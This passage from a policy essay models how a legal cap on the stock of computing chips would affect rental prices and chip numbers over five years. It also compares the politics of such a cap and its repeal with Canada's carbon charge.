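The assumptions behind the table are that demand grows by 50 percent a year, the elasticity is 1, and 10 million chips are renting at $2 an hour when the limit starts.

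| Permitted growth in the stock | Price after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Chips after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $6.75 | $15.19 | 10 million |
| 25 percent a year | $2.40 | $3.46 | $4.98 | 31 million |
| None for one year, then 50 percent a year | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 51 million |

Under the last version, the price rises once and voters can get used to it, but the stock grows fivefold. A strict freeze keeps the stock at its starting level, but the price rises every year, giving opponents more to complain about. The middle course slows the growth of both the stock and the price. Legislators who want a strict and popular limit would have to hope that demand grows slowly or that software comes to need less computing.

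They could not promise voters a particular price either. Canada's government set its charge per tonne in advance, so anyone could work out how much it would add to the cost of a tank of petrol. Under a chip stock limit, the market would set the price, and a sudden increase in demand could double it even if the law had not changed.

Repealing a production limit would also bring slower relief than repeal did in Canada, where the charge disappeared from petrol prices overnight. If chip factories had closed lines or switched to other products, new chips might take a year or more to reach data centres in large numbers. A politician who promised to end the limit might face the next election before users saw much difference. If a possession limit had left working chips switched off, owners could turn them back on the day it was repealed.
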